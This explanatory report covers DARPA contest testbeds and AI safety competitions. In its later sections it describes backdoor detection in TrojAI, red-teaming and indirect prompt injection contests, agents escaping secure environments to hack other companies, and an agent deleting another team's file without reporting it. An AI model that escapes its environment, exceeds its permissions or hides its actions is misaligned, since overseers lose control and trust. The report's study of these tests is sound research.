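A user writes one configuration file that names the systems to run and gives each a number of processor cores, an amount of memory and a budget for language models. Three commands then do the work:

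- `prepare` builds the chosen systems, which the user can keep for later projects.
- `build-target` compiles the software under test, with any extra checks the systems need.
- `run` starts the search for flaws and collects the PoVs and patches.

The systems exchange results as they run by copying files to a shared folder. For example, a fuzzer from one team might put a crashing input there, and a patching agent from another could then try to repair the flaw. If one system crashes, the others can continue. The framework blocks any language model request that would exceed a system's budget, which should let researchers compare systems at equal cost.

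To test the framework, Chin and colleagues adapted the three parts of Atlantis that find flaws. This took about eight person-days, mostly spent replacing connections to the contest's infrastructure. They left out some components, including one that had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results in the contest. They ran Atlantis on eight projects, ranging from 3,000 to nearly 2 million lines of code, for up to 24 hours each. A single 32-core computer was enough, with half of its cores used to find flaws.

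The test revealed 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. Each run could spend up to $50 on language models, so if each project needed only one run, the models cost at most $400 in total, or $40 per bug. When Chin and colleagues wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded about the other six. In an August 2026 abstract, Chin and colleagues reported only seven bugs in six projects, one of high severity. The abstract doesn't explain the change, but maintainers may have rejected some of the earlier reports.

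This is good evidence that Atlantis can work without its original cloud, but weaker evidence that it is better than ordinary fuzzing, because Chin and colleagues reported no results from a plain fuzzer on the same projects. By August they had also adapted components from every other finalist, so researchers can now try combining them.

OpenSSF, which is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, accepted OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, says OpenSSF's role is to provide a neutral home and connect the developers with maintainers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and their Team Atlanta colleagues still do most of the development. Chin and colleagues thank OpenSSF for its support but name no source of funding. DARPA's prize money is probably paying for some of the work through Team Atlanta's donation to Georgia Tech.

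Diecks also reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong despite passing every automatic check. A shared framework therefore doesn't remove the need for human review. Choosing among patches from several systems did at least as well as relying on the best single system.

Kim had hoped to make CRSs a standard part of OSS-Fuzz, which would have brought them to a thousand projects at once. Google has instead added its own system. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in July that OSS-Fuzz would use CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, to write patches for memory errors in C and C++ projects. Google's engineers review each patch during the trial period. The announcement doesn't mention AIxCC or its systems.

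### Payments for work on real software

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real-world software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they dealt with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000.

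These figures are hard to reconcile. At $10,000 per project, DARPA would have made 83 awards to spend $830,000, but the teams found flaws in "more than 30" projects. Several teams may have received money for the same project, or DARPA may have paid $10,000 per vulnerability instead.

At that price, each flaw cost DARPA more than the $4,500 to $5,000 spent on computing per distinct flaw in the final. But the money also covered people's time, and the results were worth more because a repair to SQLite protects everyone who installs the new version, while a planted flaw disappears when the contest ends. The offer was closer to a true inducement prize than the semifinal awards were, because DARPA kept the $570,000 that nobody earned.

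Some teams have continued without the incentive. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives these totals for work after the contest, some of which probably overlap with the 83:

| Team | Flaws reported | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 of them patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
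| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

Confirmations are a better measure than reports. Of the first two teams' 87 findings, 60 (about 70 percent) had been confirmed. The rest may be wrong, unimportant or still waiting for an answer.

### Reporting the flaws from the final

The organisers also had to deal with the real flaws that the systems found during the contest. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews. OSTIF chose the company Ada Logics to reproduce each finding before anyone contacted a maintainer. Maintainers already receive many worthless AI-written reports, and the maintainers of curl had closed their bug bounty program because of them.

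Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidate flaws, according to Woeste of OSTIF. That is more than DARPA's original 18 and the 25 in Zhang and colleagues' study. But a reproducible crash was not necessarily a security flaw. Some projects had already changed the faulty code, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the flaws. Others fell outside a project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to prevent. Apache POI's developers, for example, warn users that processing a document may cause any type of exception (a reported error that can stop a program), so they don't treat exceptions as vulnerabilities.

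This makes the zero-day total less impressive, since more than half of it came from POI and one other library. Woeste doesn't say how many of the bugs maintainers accepted as security flaws. A reliable crash was enough to score in AIxCC, but a maintainer also has to decide whether the crash matters. Woeste suggests that future systems read a project's documentation first and discard findings its developers would reject.

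Teams also had to learn how to approach maintainers. Some maintainers thought it too aggressive for a stranger to begin by submitting an AI-written patch for inclusion in their code. Participants at an OpenSSF meeting suggested opening a report first, explaining how the team had found the flaw, and attaching the patch for consideration. Diecks told OpenSSF that the maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, appreciated the repairs and new harnesses from the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain.

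### Slow uptake in critical infrastructure

DARPA justified the contest by citing the danger to hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure, but operators of these facilities have been slow to adopt the systems. The agency has briefed industry councils and introduced teams to possible users. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Other organisations didn't understand how the technology would work on their equipment, thought their own staff were sufficient, or were interested but couldn't get permission.

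The contest's design probably contributed to the delay, because AIxCC systems relied on source code and online language models. Kim explained that hospitals and government agencies often have only the compiled program and may have to test it on computers without internet access. Team Atlanta therefore began adding models that can run locally and tools for compiled programs. The contest had given teams little reason to prepare for these conditions, and only one finalist used a language model it had trained further itself.

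Trail of Bits has had the most success, working with the Department of Health and Human Services to find and fix flaws in medical devices. But the devices' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, usually comes in compiled form, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for it. DARPA's move from compiled programs in the CGC to source code in AIxCC suited open-source maintainers better than it suited the operators of old industrial machines.

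Companies have adopted the technology more readily. Theori sells a service based on its system, now called Xint, and has used it to find flaws in the database programs Redis, Postgres and MariaDB. Samsung, whose researchers were part of Team Atlanta, began using Atlantis on its own projects soon after the contest. Four of Kim's doctoral students formed a company to look for flaws in smart contracts, programs that carry out financial transactions automatically. Trail of Bits has decided against selling Buttercup because that would fundamentally change its business.

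The finalists argue that their systems remain useful because they cost much less to run than a frontier model searching a large project by itself. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on such a search without realising it. That may be true of careless use, but Brunson has an interest in the comparison, and the finalists' systems also use paid commercial models. Their cost advantage will last only if they can continue to rely on fuzzing and other cheap tools for much of their work.

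### The cost of keeping the test open

The parts of AIxCC still in use are the ones somebody had a reason to adapt: Xint, the laptop version of Buttercup, FuzzingBrain, and the pieces of the other systems inside OSS-CRS. The scored test is no longer offered as a service. A newcomer can download the scoring software but can't get an official score to compare with Team Atlanta's 392.8.

Making all seven published systems usable would have cost about $45,000 if each took eight person-days, as Atlantis did, and an engineer costs $200,000 a year. Outsiders would need longer than people who knew the code, and somebody would have to keep the systems up to date, but even several times that amount would have been tiny compared with the $29.5 million in prizes.

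A permanent test would have cost more, but still little compared with the contest. The table shows the estimated annual cost of a small service that scores ten systems a year, assuming the sponsor pays for their computing at the final's average of about $51,000 per system. The staffing figures are guesses.

| Annual expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the API, scoring software and builds | Two engineers | $400,000 |
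| Computing and language models | Ten runs at $51,000 | $510,000 |
| New secret flaws | 63 flaws, one engineer-week each | $240,000 |
| Total | | About $1.15 million |

That is about 4 percent of the prize money. The $570,000 left over from the follow-on prizes would have paid for about six months. The flaws would have to be new each year so that language models could not have memorised them.

AIxCC was also better suited to continuous use than the CGC, because its scores depended much less on who else was competing. The organisers could have tested a newcomer's patches with the PoVs from the seven finalists, without bringing those teams back.

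## DARPA challenge testbeds that stayed in operation

Researchers can still run new systems on the test environments from two other groups of DARPA challenges. Northeastern University now operates Colosseum, a machine that imitates radio traffic and came from the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge of 2016 to 2019. Gazebo, a free program that simulates robots, is older than the two challenges that used it.

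### What Colosseum does

Phones, Wi-Fi routers, radars and military radios share a limited range of frequencies, called the spectrum. Regulators mostly assign fixed bands to specific users, so one band can be crowded while the next is idle. DARPA wanted radios that would use AI to coordinate which frequencies each one used and when. Thirty teams from five countries signed up to compete, and DARPA awarded more than $17 million in prizes over three events, according to *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019).

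Testing such radios outdoors could have disrupted licensed users, and no two teams would have faced the same conditions. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory therefore built Colosseum in a server room in Maryland. It has 128 nodes, each a computer connected to a radio that engineers can reprogram. Each radio has two channels, for a total of 256. The radios send their signals to an emulator, which alters them as distance, buildings and movement would have done outdoors. Bonati, Johari and colleagues (2021), in *Colosseum*, give the signal that reaches radio *j* as

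*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ ∗ *h*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the signal from radio *i*, and *h*ᵢⱼ describes the path between radios *i* and *j*. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means adding up delayed and weakened copies of the signal, such as an echo from a building. Each radio receives the sum of all transmissions, including interference. With 256 channels at each end, there are 65,536 paths to calculate in real time.

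Colosseum's emulator allows at most four copies of a signal per path, with delays of up to 5.12 microseconds. A radio wave travels about 1.5 kilometres in that time, slightly more than the diagonal of a square kilometre, which is the largest area it can emulate.

DARPA released more than 100 scenarios, which specified the terrain, the radios' movements and the messages they had to deliver. In "Alleys of Austin", five squads of nine soldiers, each with a drone, move through the city. They exchange voice messages for five minutes, then add images and video, and finally send much more data. The emulator replays stored path data, so every team could face identical conditions. A traffic generator supplied the messages and recorded how many arrived and how quickly.

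The second preliminary event, in December 2018, included a useful baseline that the CGC final lacked. In the last round, each of the eight remaining teams had to repeat an earlier scenario with its radios' intelligence switched on and then off, and score higher with it on.

### The handover and its cost

On September 3, 2019, seven weeks before the final, DARPA's *World’s Most Powerful RF Emulator to Become National Wireless Research Asset* (2019) announced that Colosseum would move to Northeastern University and join Platforms for Advanced Wireless Research, a program of shared test sites funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). DARPA and NSF had chosen the university's proposal through a competitive review.

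The laboratory took Colosseum to Los Angeles for the final on October 23, and Northeastern expected it in Massachusetts the following month. The university planned to open it to researchers in April 2020, and by that October it was running and open to researchers with NSF funding.

Colosseum cost about $20 million to build, more than DARPA awarded in prizes. NSF's award record lists $4,391,240 for October 2019 to September 2024, partly to adapt the contest software to general research and add tools for creating scenarios. Northeastern University put NSF's contribution at $5 million in 2019 and $6 million in 2020, perhaps because it counted related grants. Its *Colosseum* (2020) also lists $2 million of the university's own money.

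The recorded award and the university's contribution total about $6.4 million, or an average of $1.3 million a year over the five-year grant. This only roughly indicates the running cost, because it includes upgrades and leaves out money from other sponsors. It is still close to the $1.15 million a year estimated above for a permanent version of the AIxCC test.

### Who uses Colosseum now

In 2020, Colosseum was free for researchers with NSF funding, and free for two years for defense researchers. Northeastern was still working out what to charge companies. Each team gets a weekly budget of tokens for time on Colosseum, much like the system that had given contestants equal access.

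*Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (Melodia, Basagni and colleagues, 2023) reports that by May 2023 Colosseum had 98 teams, more than three times the number that entered the contest, with more than 500 users from 65 institutions. The figures don't show how many were active, and much of the published work about Colosseum comes from Northeastern itself.

Northeastern, which operates Colosseum, now also promotes it for testing Open RAN, an approach to mobile networks in which base stations have open interfaces and can combine parts from different manufacturers. A phone company can test experimental AI control software on a copy of a real neighbourhood in Colosseum instead of on its customers. Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *Colosseum*, describe how users make these copies. Users take a three-dimensional model of the place, calculate how radio waves would travel through it, and load the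 results into the emulator. They then send a known signal through the emulator to check that the results match the calculations.

Users can move the same software to Arena, an indoor laboratory at Northeastern with 64 ceiling antennas, and then to outdoor sites. Melodia and colleagues ran matching experiments on Colosseum and Arena to compare the emulator with real radio conditions.

Colosseum is still in use. *AI-Powered Connected Future* (2026), a Northeastern University brochure from June, lists it among the university's facilities, and Colosseum's user documentation offers round-the-clock access and accounts for new teams. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), published in August, reports an experiment in which a mobile network and a Wi-Fi network shared the same frequencies.

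The equipment is aging. The documentation still lists the original servers and graphics processors, although Polese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Northeastern was replacing the servers. The testbed got newer computers for training AI models through a Massachusetts state program. In 2021 the operators planned to emulate areas of 100 by 100 kilometres, but *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) still gives the limit as one square kilometre.

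Polese and colleagues list NSF, the O-RAN Alliance (an industry group), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and the Army Research Laboratory among their sponsors. It is unclear who has paid for Colosseum's daily operation since the original NSF grant was due to end in September 2024.

Northeastern kept the testbed but did not continue the competition. Some of DARPA's scenarios remain available, and Bonati and colleagues used one of them, "Alleys of Austin", to compare ways of relaying data through drones. To get a score comparable with those of the 2019 finalists, a new team would also need opponents, because teams had to share the spectrum in each match.

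### Gazebo

Development of Gazebo began in 2002 at the University of Southern California. The program simulates the motion of a robot and the objects around it, as well as the readings from the robot's cameras and other sensors, so engineers can test control software without risking a real machine.

DARPA ran its Robotics Challenge from 2012 to 2015 to develop robots that could help in disasters, in places too dangerous for people. It paid the Open Source Robotics Foundation, a nonprofit, to adapt the robot simulator Gazebo for the contest. In June 2013, teams used Gazebo to control a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The simulation let DARPA compare many teams' software without buying a robot for each. The best teams received real Atlas robots for the later rounds.

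DARPA used the simulator again in the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. Robots had to explore tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves, and find objects such as backpacks and phones. A virtual competition ran alongside the physical one, so a team could take part without owning a robot.

In 2017 the developers of the Gazebo simulator began a redesigned version called Ignition, which the Subterranean Challenge used. After a trademark problem in 2022, they renamed Ignition to Gazebo and the original version to Gazebo Classic. They stopped supporting Gazebo Classic in early 2025, so anyone who wants to repeat the 2013 contest must either use unsupported software or convert the robot and its surroundings to the new version.

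The foundation has paid for development with contracts and donations from public and private organisations. In December 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, bought the foundation's commercial arm, which employed many of the main developers. The foundation kept responsibility for the open-source projects, and in 2024 it created the Open Source Robotics Alliance, whose member companies pay fees to support them. The foundation also maintains the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of tools for writing robot software. People who use those tools often need a simulator, which steadily brings Gazebo users who may not know about DARPA's contests.

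### What the surviving testbeds had in common

The table compares Colosseum and Gazebo with the test environments of the three competition series covered earlier. "Host" means an organisation responsible for the test environment after the contest.

| | Colosseum | Gazebo | Vehicle races | CGC | AIxCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named host | Northeastern University | Open Source Robotics Foundation | None | MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the archive | None for the scored test |
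| Operating budget | NSF grant and university money at first | Contracts and donations, later also membership fees | None | None known for a scoring service | None known for a scoring service |
| Users beyond the contestants | Wireless researchers | Robotics researchers and companies | None for the courses | A small share of fuzzing researchers | A few, including a student contest |
| General-purpose design | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
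| Plan before the final | Transfer to a new host | Host already in place | None known | Public recording of the contest | Open-source release of winners' systems |

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) shows that a testbed needs more than a host and an early plan to stay in operation. It had both, but neither DARPA nor MIT Lincoln Laboratory committed to scoring new machines. The plan for Colosseum included a working service and money to run it.

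The clearest difference between the two groups is that the testbeds that stayed in operation had operating budgets, most likely because their general-purpose design made them worth funding. Colosseum can run almost any radio software within its frequency range, and Gazebo can simulate robots that have nothing to do with disasters or caves. In both cases, DARPA added contest tasks and scoring to an environment that was useful without them. DECREE, by contrast, was built only for the CGC, which discouraged later users.

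AIxCC is harder to explain this way. Its tasks used real software, yet its cloud environment closed after the contest. One difference is that the AIxCC test would need new secret flaws every year, so its host would have to keep writing tasks as well as maintaining equipment. A wireless researcher can use the same Colosseum scenario for years, because the aim is usually to compare designs under known conditions.

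Cost may matter too. Few universities could build their own $20 million radio emulator, so it makes sense to share one. Researchers have less need of a central service for the CGC software, which runs on ordinary computers. DARPA may also have been lucky that NSF, which was already paying for a network of wireless test sites, wanted Colosseum when DARPA needed a home for it.

Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. If the answers in the table were all yes or no and decided by coin toss, each of the five points would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the testbeds' survival in all five cases. The chance that at least one point would match is 1 − (31/32)⁵, or about 15 percent. The real evidence is weaker, because several answers are matters of judgement and the points affect one another. For example, it is easier to get a budget for a testbed with many users. Colosseum and Gazebo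 are also in the comparison because they lasted. A fair test would include every DARPA challenge, especially any whose test environment had a host and a budget but closed anyway.

Gazebo is also weak evidence that a contest can create a lasting facility, since it had existed for ten years before DARPA used it. Colosseum is the only one of the five that DARPA had built for a contest and then passed on in working order. Its example proves that such a handover is possible, at an annual cost that is modest compared with the price of the machine. It does not establish whether the CGC would have stayed in operation if DARPA had arranged the same terms in 2016.

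## Contests already used to test AI safety

DARPA's contests scored machines on how well they did a job. A few other competitions have tested safety, for example whether a model contains a hidden defect or whether people can get past its safeguards. These have been far cheaper. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, offered $300,000 in its largest contest, about 1 percent of the AIxCC prize money.

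### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

The longest of these efforts was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It dealt with backdoors, also called trojans, which are behaviors deliberately hidden in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. An organization that gets a model from a supplier often can't examine the training data, and IARPA wanted a way to check the finished model.

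IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, selected research teams through a call for proposals and funded their work. The program was therefore not an inducement prize, but it scored teams like one. The teams competed in repeated rounds from 2020 to 2024, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, hosted a public leaderboard, which was also open to teams without IARPA funding. The program's cost is unclear.

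For each round, the evaluators prepared a set of clean models and a set with planted backdoors. Entrants submitted a detector, a program that examines a model and predicts whether it has a backdoor. The evaluators then ran the detectors on models that the entrants had never seen. Almost half of the models had backdoors, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), so random guessing would have been right about half the time. NIST could keep its models secret even during scoring because the detectors ran on its server, whereas DARPA had to reveal its desert route to the teams before they could race.

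The first round, in June 2020, used models that classify images. Later rounds covered models that answer questions, detect objects, learn by trial and error, or look for malware in PDF files. Large language models followed in April 2024. In June and October 2024, the evaluators held rounds in which entrants had to remove a backdoor without otherwise changing the model's behavior.

The results became less encouraging as the models grew. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare, but in large models the signs of a backdoor were too faint. Other teams worked backward to reconstruct the trigger, which took much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, according to Reese and colleagues. Methods that worked on images often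 failed on text, and nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain it was gone. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's large language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs.

IARPA learned how poorly the methods carried over from one task to another because it kept changing the task for four years. None of DARPA's three competition series did this for so long. A single contest on image models in 2020 would probably have made the methods look much more promising.

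The evaluators had the same trouble with their answer key as the organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose programs contained flaws that nobody had planted. Some models had developed weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them like planted ones. A detector that flags such a model has found a real danger, but the result counts as a false alarm if the answer key lists the model as clean.

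IARPA attracted fewer outside researchers than it had hoped. The contest has ended, but anyone can still download its models under an open license, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* used them to test a new detector in 2025. As with the CGC, outsiders have used the archive most.

### From DEF CON to paid red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In August 2023, DEF CON, the hacking conference where Mayhem had played against human teams, hosted a public red-teaming event for language models. The AI Village, a community group at the conference, organised it with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, and the White House supported it. AI companies supplied eight models. Participants had 50 minutes each to make a model do something it shouldn't, such as state a falsehood. They submitted the conversations for points, and the top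 prizes were graphics processors.

The 2,244 participants produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, or about eight per person, and the organisers later published data from the event. The event showed that thousands of people would do this work for almost no money, but 50 minutes was too short to measure how the models would withstand a skilled and patient attacker.

Gray Swan has since run public red teaming as a series of paid contests on a website called the Arena, which opened in September 2024. According to its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, even the best-defended models in the first contest usually failed within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

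The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Entrants attacked AI agents in 44 simulated jobs in areas such as finance, health care and customer support. To score, they had to make an agent break a stated rule, for example by disclosing someone's private records. The agents used 22 models from eight companies, including some not yet public, and entrants did not know which model they were attacking.

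*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that AI systems judged the submissions first and that government experts were available for appeals. The British institute coordinated the judging with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. Every model failed repeatedly on each of the 44 tasks.

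In the last quarter of 2025, Gray Swan held a narrower contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The British institute and AI companies again sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents with tools for fields such as shopping and finance, 15 involved programming, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen.

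In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, with 7 as the threshold. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so another reasonable threshold might have changed the result for some borderline attacks.

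The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
| Length | About four weeks | Three weeks |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
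| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per entrant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The very low cost of the attacks in the last row excludes spending on Gray Swan's staff, building the scenarios and running the models.

Turnout fell almost exactly in proportion to the prize money, but two contests are too few to establish that money was the reason, especially since the later one was shorter and demanded more technical skill. Fredrikson told Kahn that the need for more skill had shrunk the pool of people able and willing to attack the best models. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

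### How to read the success rates

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a try, so rates from different contests can hardly be compared without knowing their denominators. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7 percent for the first contest, almost four times the figure in the table. It divides successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts. In the later contest, entrants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They succeeded in 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

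Comparisons within one contest are better. In the contest on indirect prompt injection, attackers succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts on each model were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need eight attempts for a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once against the Gemini model, and about 140 against the Claude model. The difference is large, but 140 attempts is not many for a determined attacker, so even the best score in the contest did not guarantee safety.

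The attempts were not independent. A few skilled entrants disproportionately influenced the results, and all entrants could choose which models and scenarios to attack. Gray Swan gave the models random names for each entrant, which at least kept people from concentrating on a famous one. It also switched off extended reasoning in most models, to be fair to those without it, but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking may therefore differ from what customers would have seen with the usual settings.

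Entrants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers usually can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker could adapt to the agent's replies.

In both contests, despite their different tasks, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. This weakens the hope that the problem will disappear by itself as models improve.

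### What the red-teaming contests left behind

Gray Swan selected 4,700 attacks from the first contest as a benchmark. It took up to five for each combination of task and model. The maximum for 22 models was 4,840, so it must have taken all five for nearly every combination. When the organisers ran these attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest, most models failed on nearly all the tasks within 10 to 100 tries. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and update it from later contests.

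Gray Swan published the testing software from the second contest, along with 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but not on any closed model. It withheld most of a larger benchmark of 2,679 attacks but offers to run it for others on request. Each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British institute and CAISI received everything.

This is much less open than the CGC archive because the attacks might still work, which is also why AIxCC's organisers held back their logs. Outsiders can try their own attacks with the published software, but they need Gray Swan's cooperation to check the ranking.

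Gray Swan repeated its contest, which DARPA never did with the CGC. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Repeating the contest brings in new scenarios and current models, so the results don't become outdated as quickly as those of a fixed benchmark.

The $300,000 contest, called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026, with new scenarios each week until November 2. The prize money came from its sponsors, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which build the kind of systems under attack. These companies would rather pay to find a weakness now than discover it after a theft. But contests that depend on their money may continue only as long as the companies find them useful.

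Running such a contest safely has become harder. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of supposedly secure internal environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked into other companies. Gray Swan tests its simulated environments for escape routes and monitors what the agents do. According to Kahn, a person must direct every agent in the Arena, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. The public contests use only models with safeguards. Gray Swan sometimes tests versions without them, but only in private, with vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

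### Prizes for building safety tests

A sponsor can also pay people to design tests instead of attacks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did this with SafeBench, which opened in 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Entrants submitted benchmarks for measuring AI risks, and a panel of researchers judged them. In April 2025 the Center awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

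The three top winners were AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection; BackdoorLLM, which covers backdoors in language models; and Cybench, which measures hacking skills. In later work, Reese and colleagues credit BackdoorLLM with evidence that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. Dziemian and colleagues compare their own contest with AgentDojo, noting that it does not cover programming agents or receive regular updates.

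The prize's contribution is less clear. AgentDojo was already public in 2024, months before the judges chose the winners, and its developers might well have built it anyway. SafeBench promised the money in advance, like an inducement prize, but in such cases it may have worked more like a recognition prize. Judging a benchmark also takes expert opinion, because no program can calculate whether a test measures the right thing.

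A newer contest avoids this difficulty by giving entrants something that a program can score. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted entries from September 1 to November 30, 2026, entrants submitted code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. The organisers ran it on recorded answers that they had never released. They used the Brier score, the average of

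(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the predicted probability of a correct answer and *y* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25. The announced rewards are a workshop presentation and authorship of a paper, and the top ten teams must publish their code. The competition is about evaluation in general, but a reliable way to predict results would also let safety testers run fewer tests.

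### What governments have planned

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security vulnerabilities. The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security were to lead the event with CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners.

No such hackathon seems to have taken place by December 2026, and neither DARPA nor CAISI appears to have opened a prize competition on AI safety since AIxCC. CAISI has instead joined Gray Swan's contests. Three of its staff are among Dziemian's co-authors, and its predecessor helped coordinate the judging in the spring of 2025. This gives the government the attack data at little cost, but Gray Swan and the sponsors largely control what the contest tests.

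In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott and colleagues. Officials may have good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret, but a prize competition needs published rules, as the organisers of the CGC learned from hiding their performance measurements.

A bill in Congress, the AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026, would direct the National Science Foundation to run AI competitions. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte support it. The minimum prize would be $1 million, according to *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Booker's office. That is more than three times the entire prize pool of Gray Swan's largest contest.

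The bill is mainly about using AI to solve problems. Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* lists national security, cybersecurity, health, energy and transportation among the bill's areas, and the only contest the bill would require is on detecting cancer. The list is broad enough that the foundation could probably choose a safety problem, but nothing in the article's description would require it to.

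Members introduced the bill in both chambers on February 9, 2026. AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists no Senate action since then, and PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House version as in committee. Neither version appears to have advanced further by December 2026. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, as a 2024 version did with the previous one, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

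### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. A contest tests only the models available during a few weeks, whereas Gray Swan aims to run its benchmarks on each new release. It had already reported on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both dated November 2026.

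Some of the benchmarks measure whether a model's safeguards prevent it from helping with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt got past the chemical weapons safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 percent. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 percent.

Another benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task when nobody is attacking it, which the red-teaming contests did not score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

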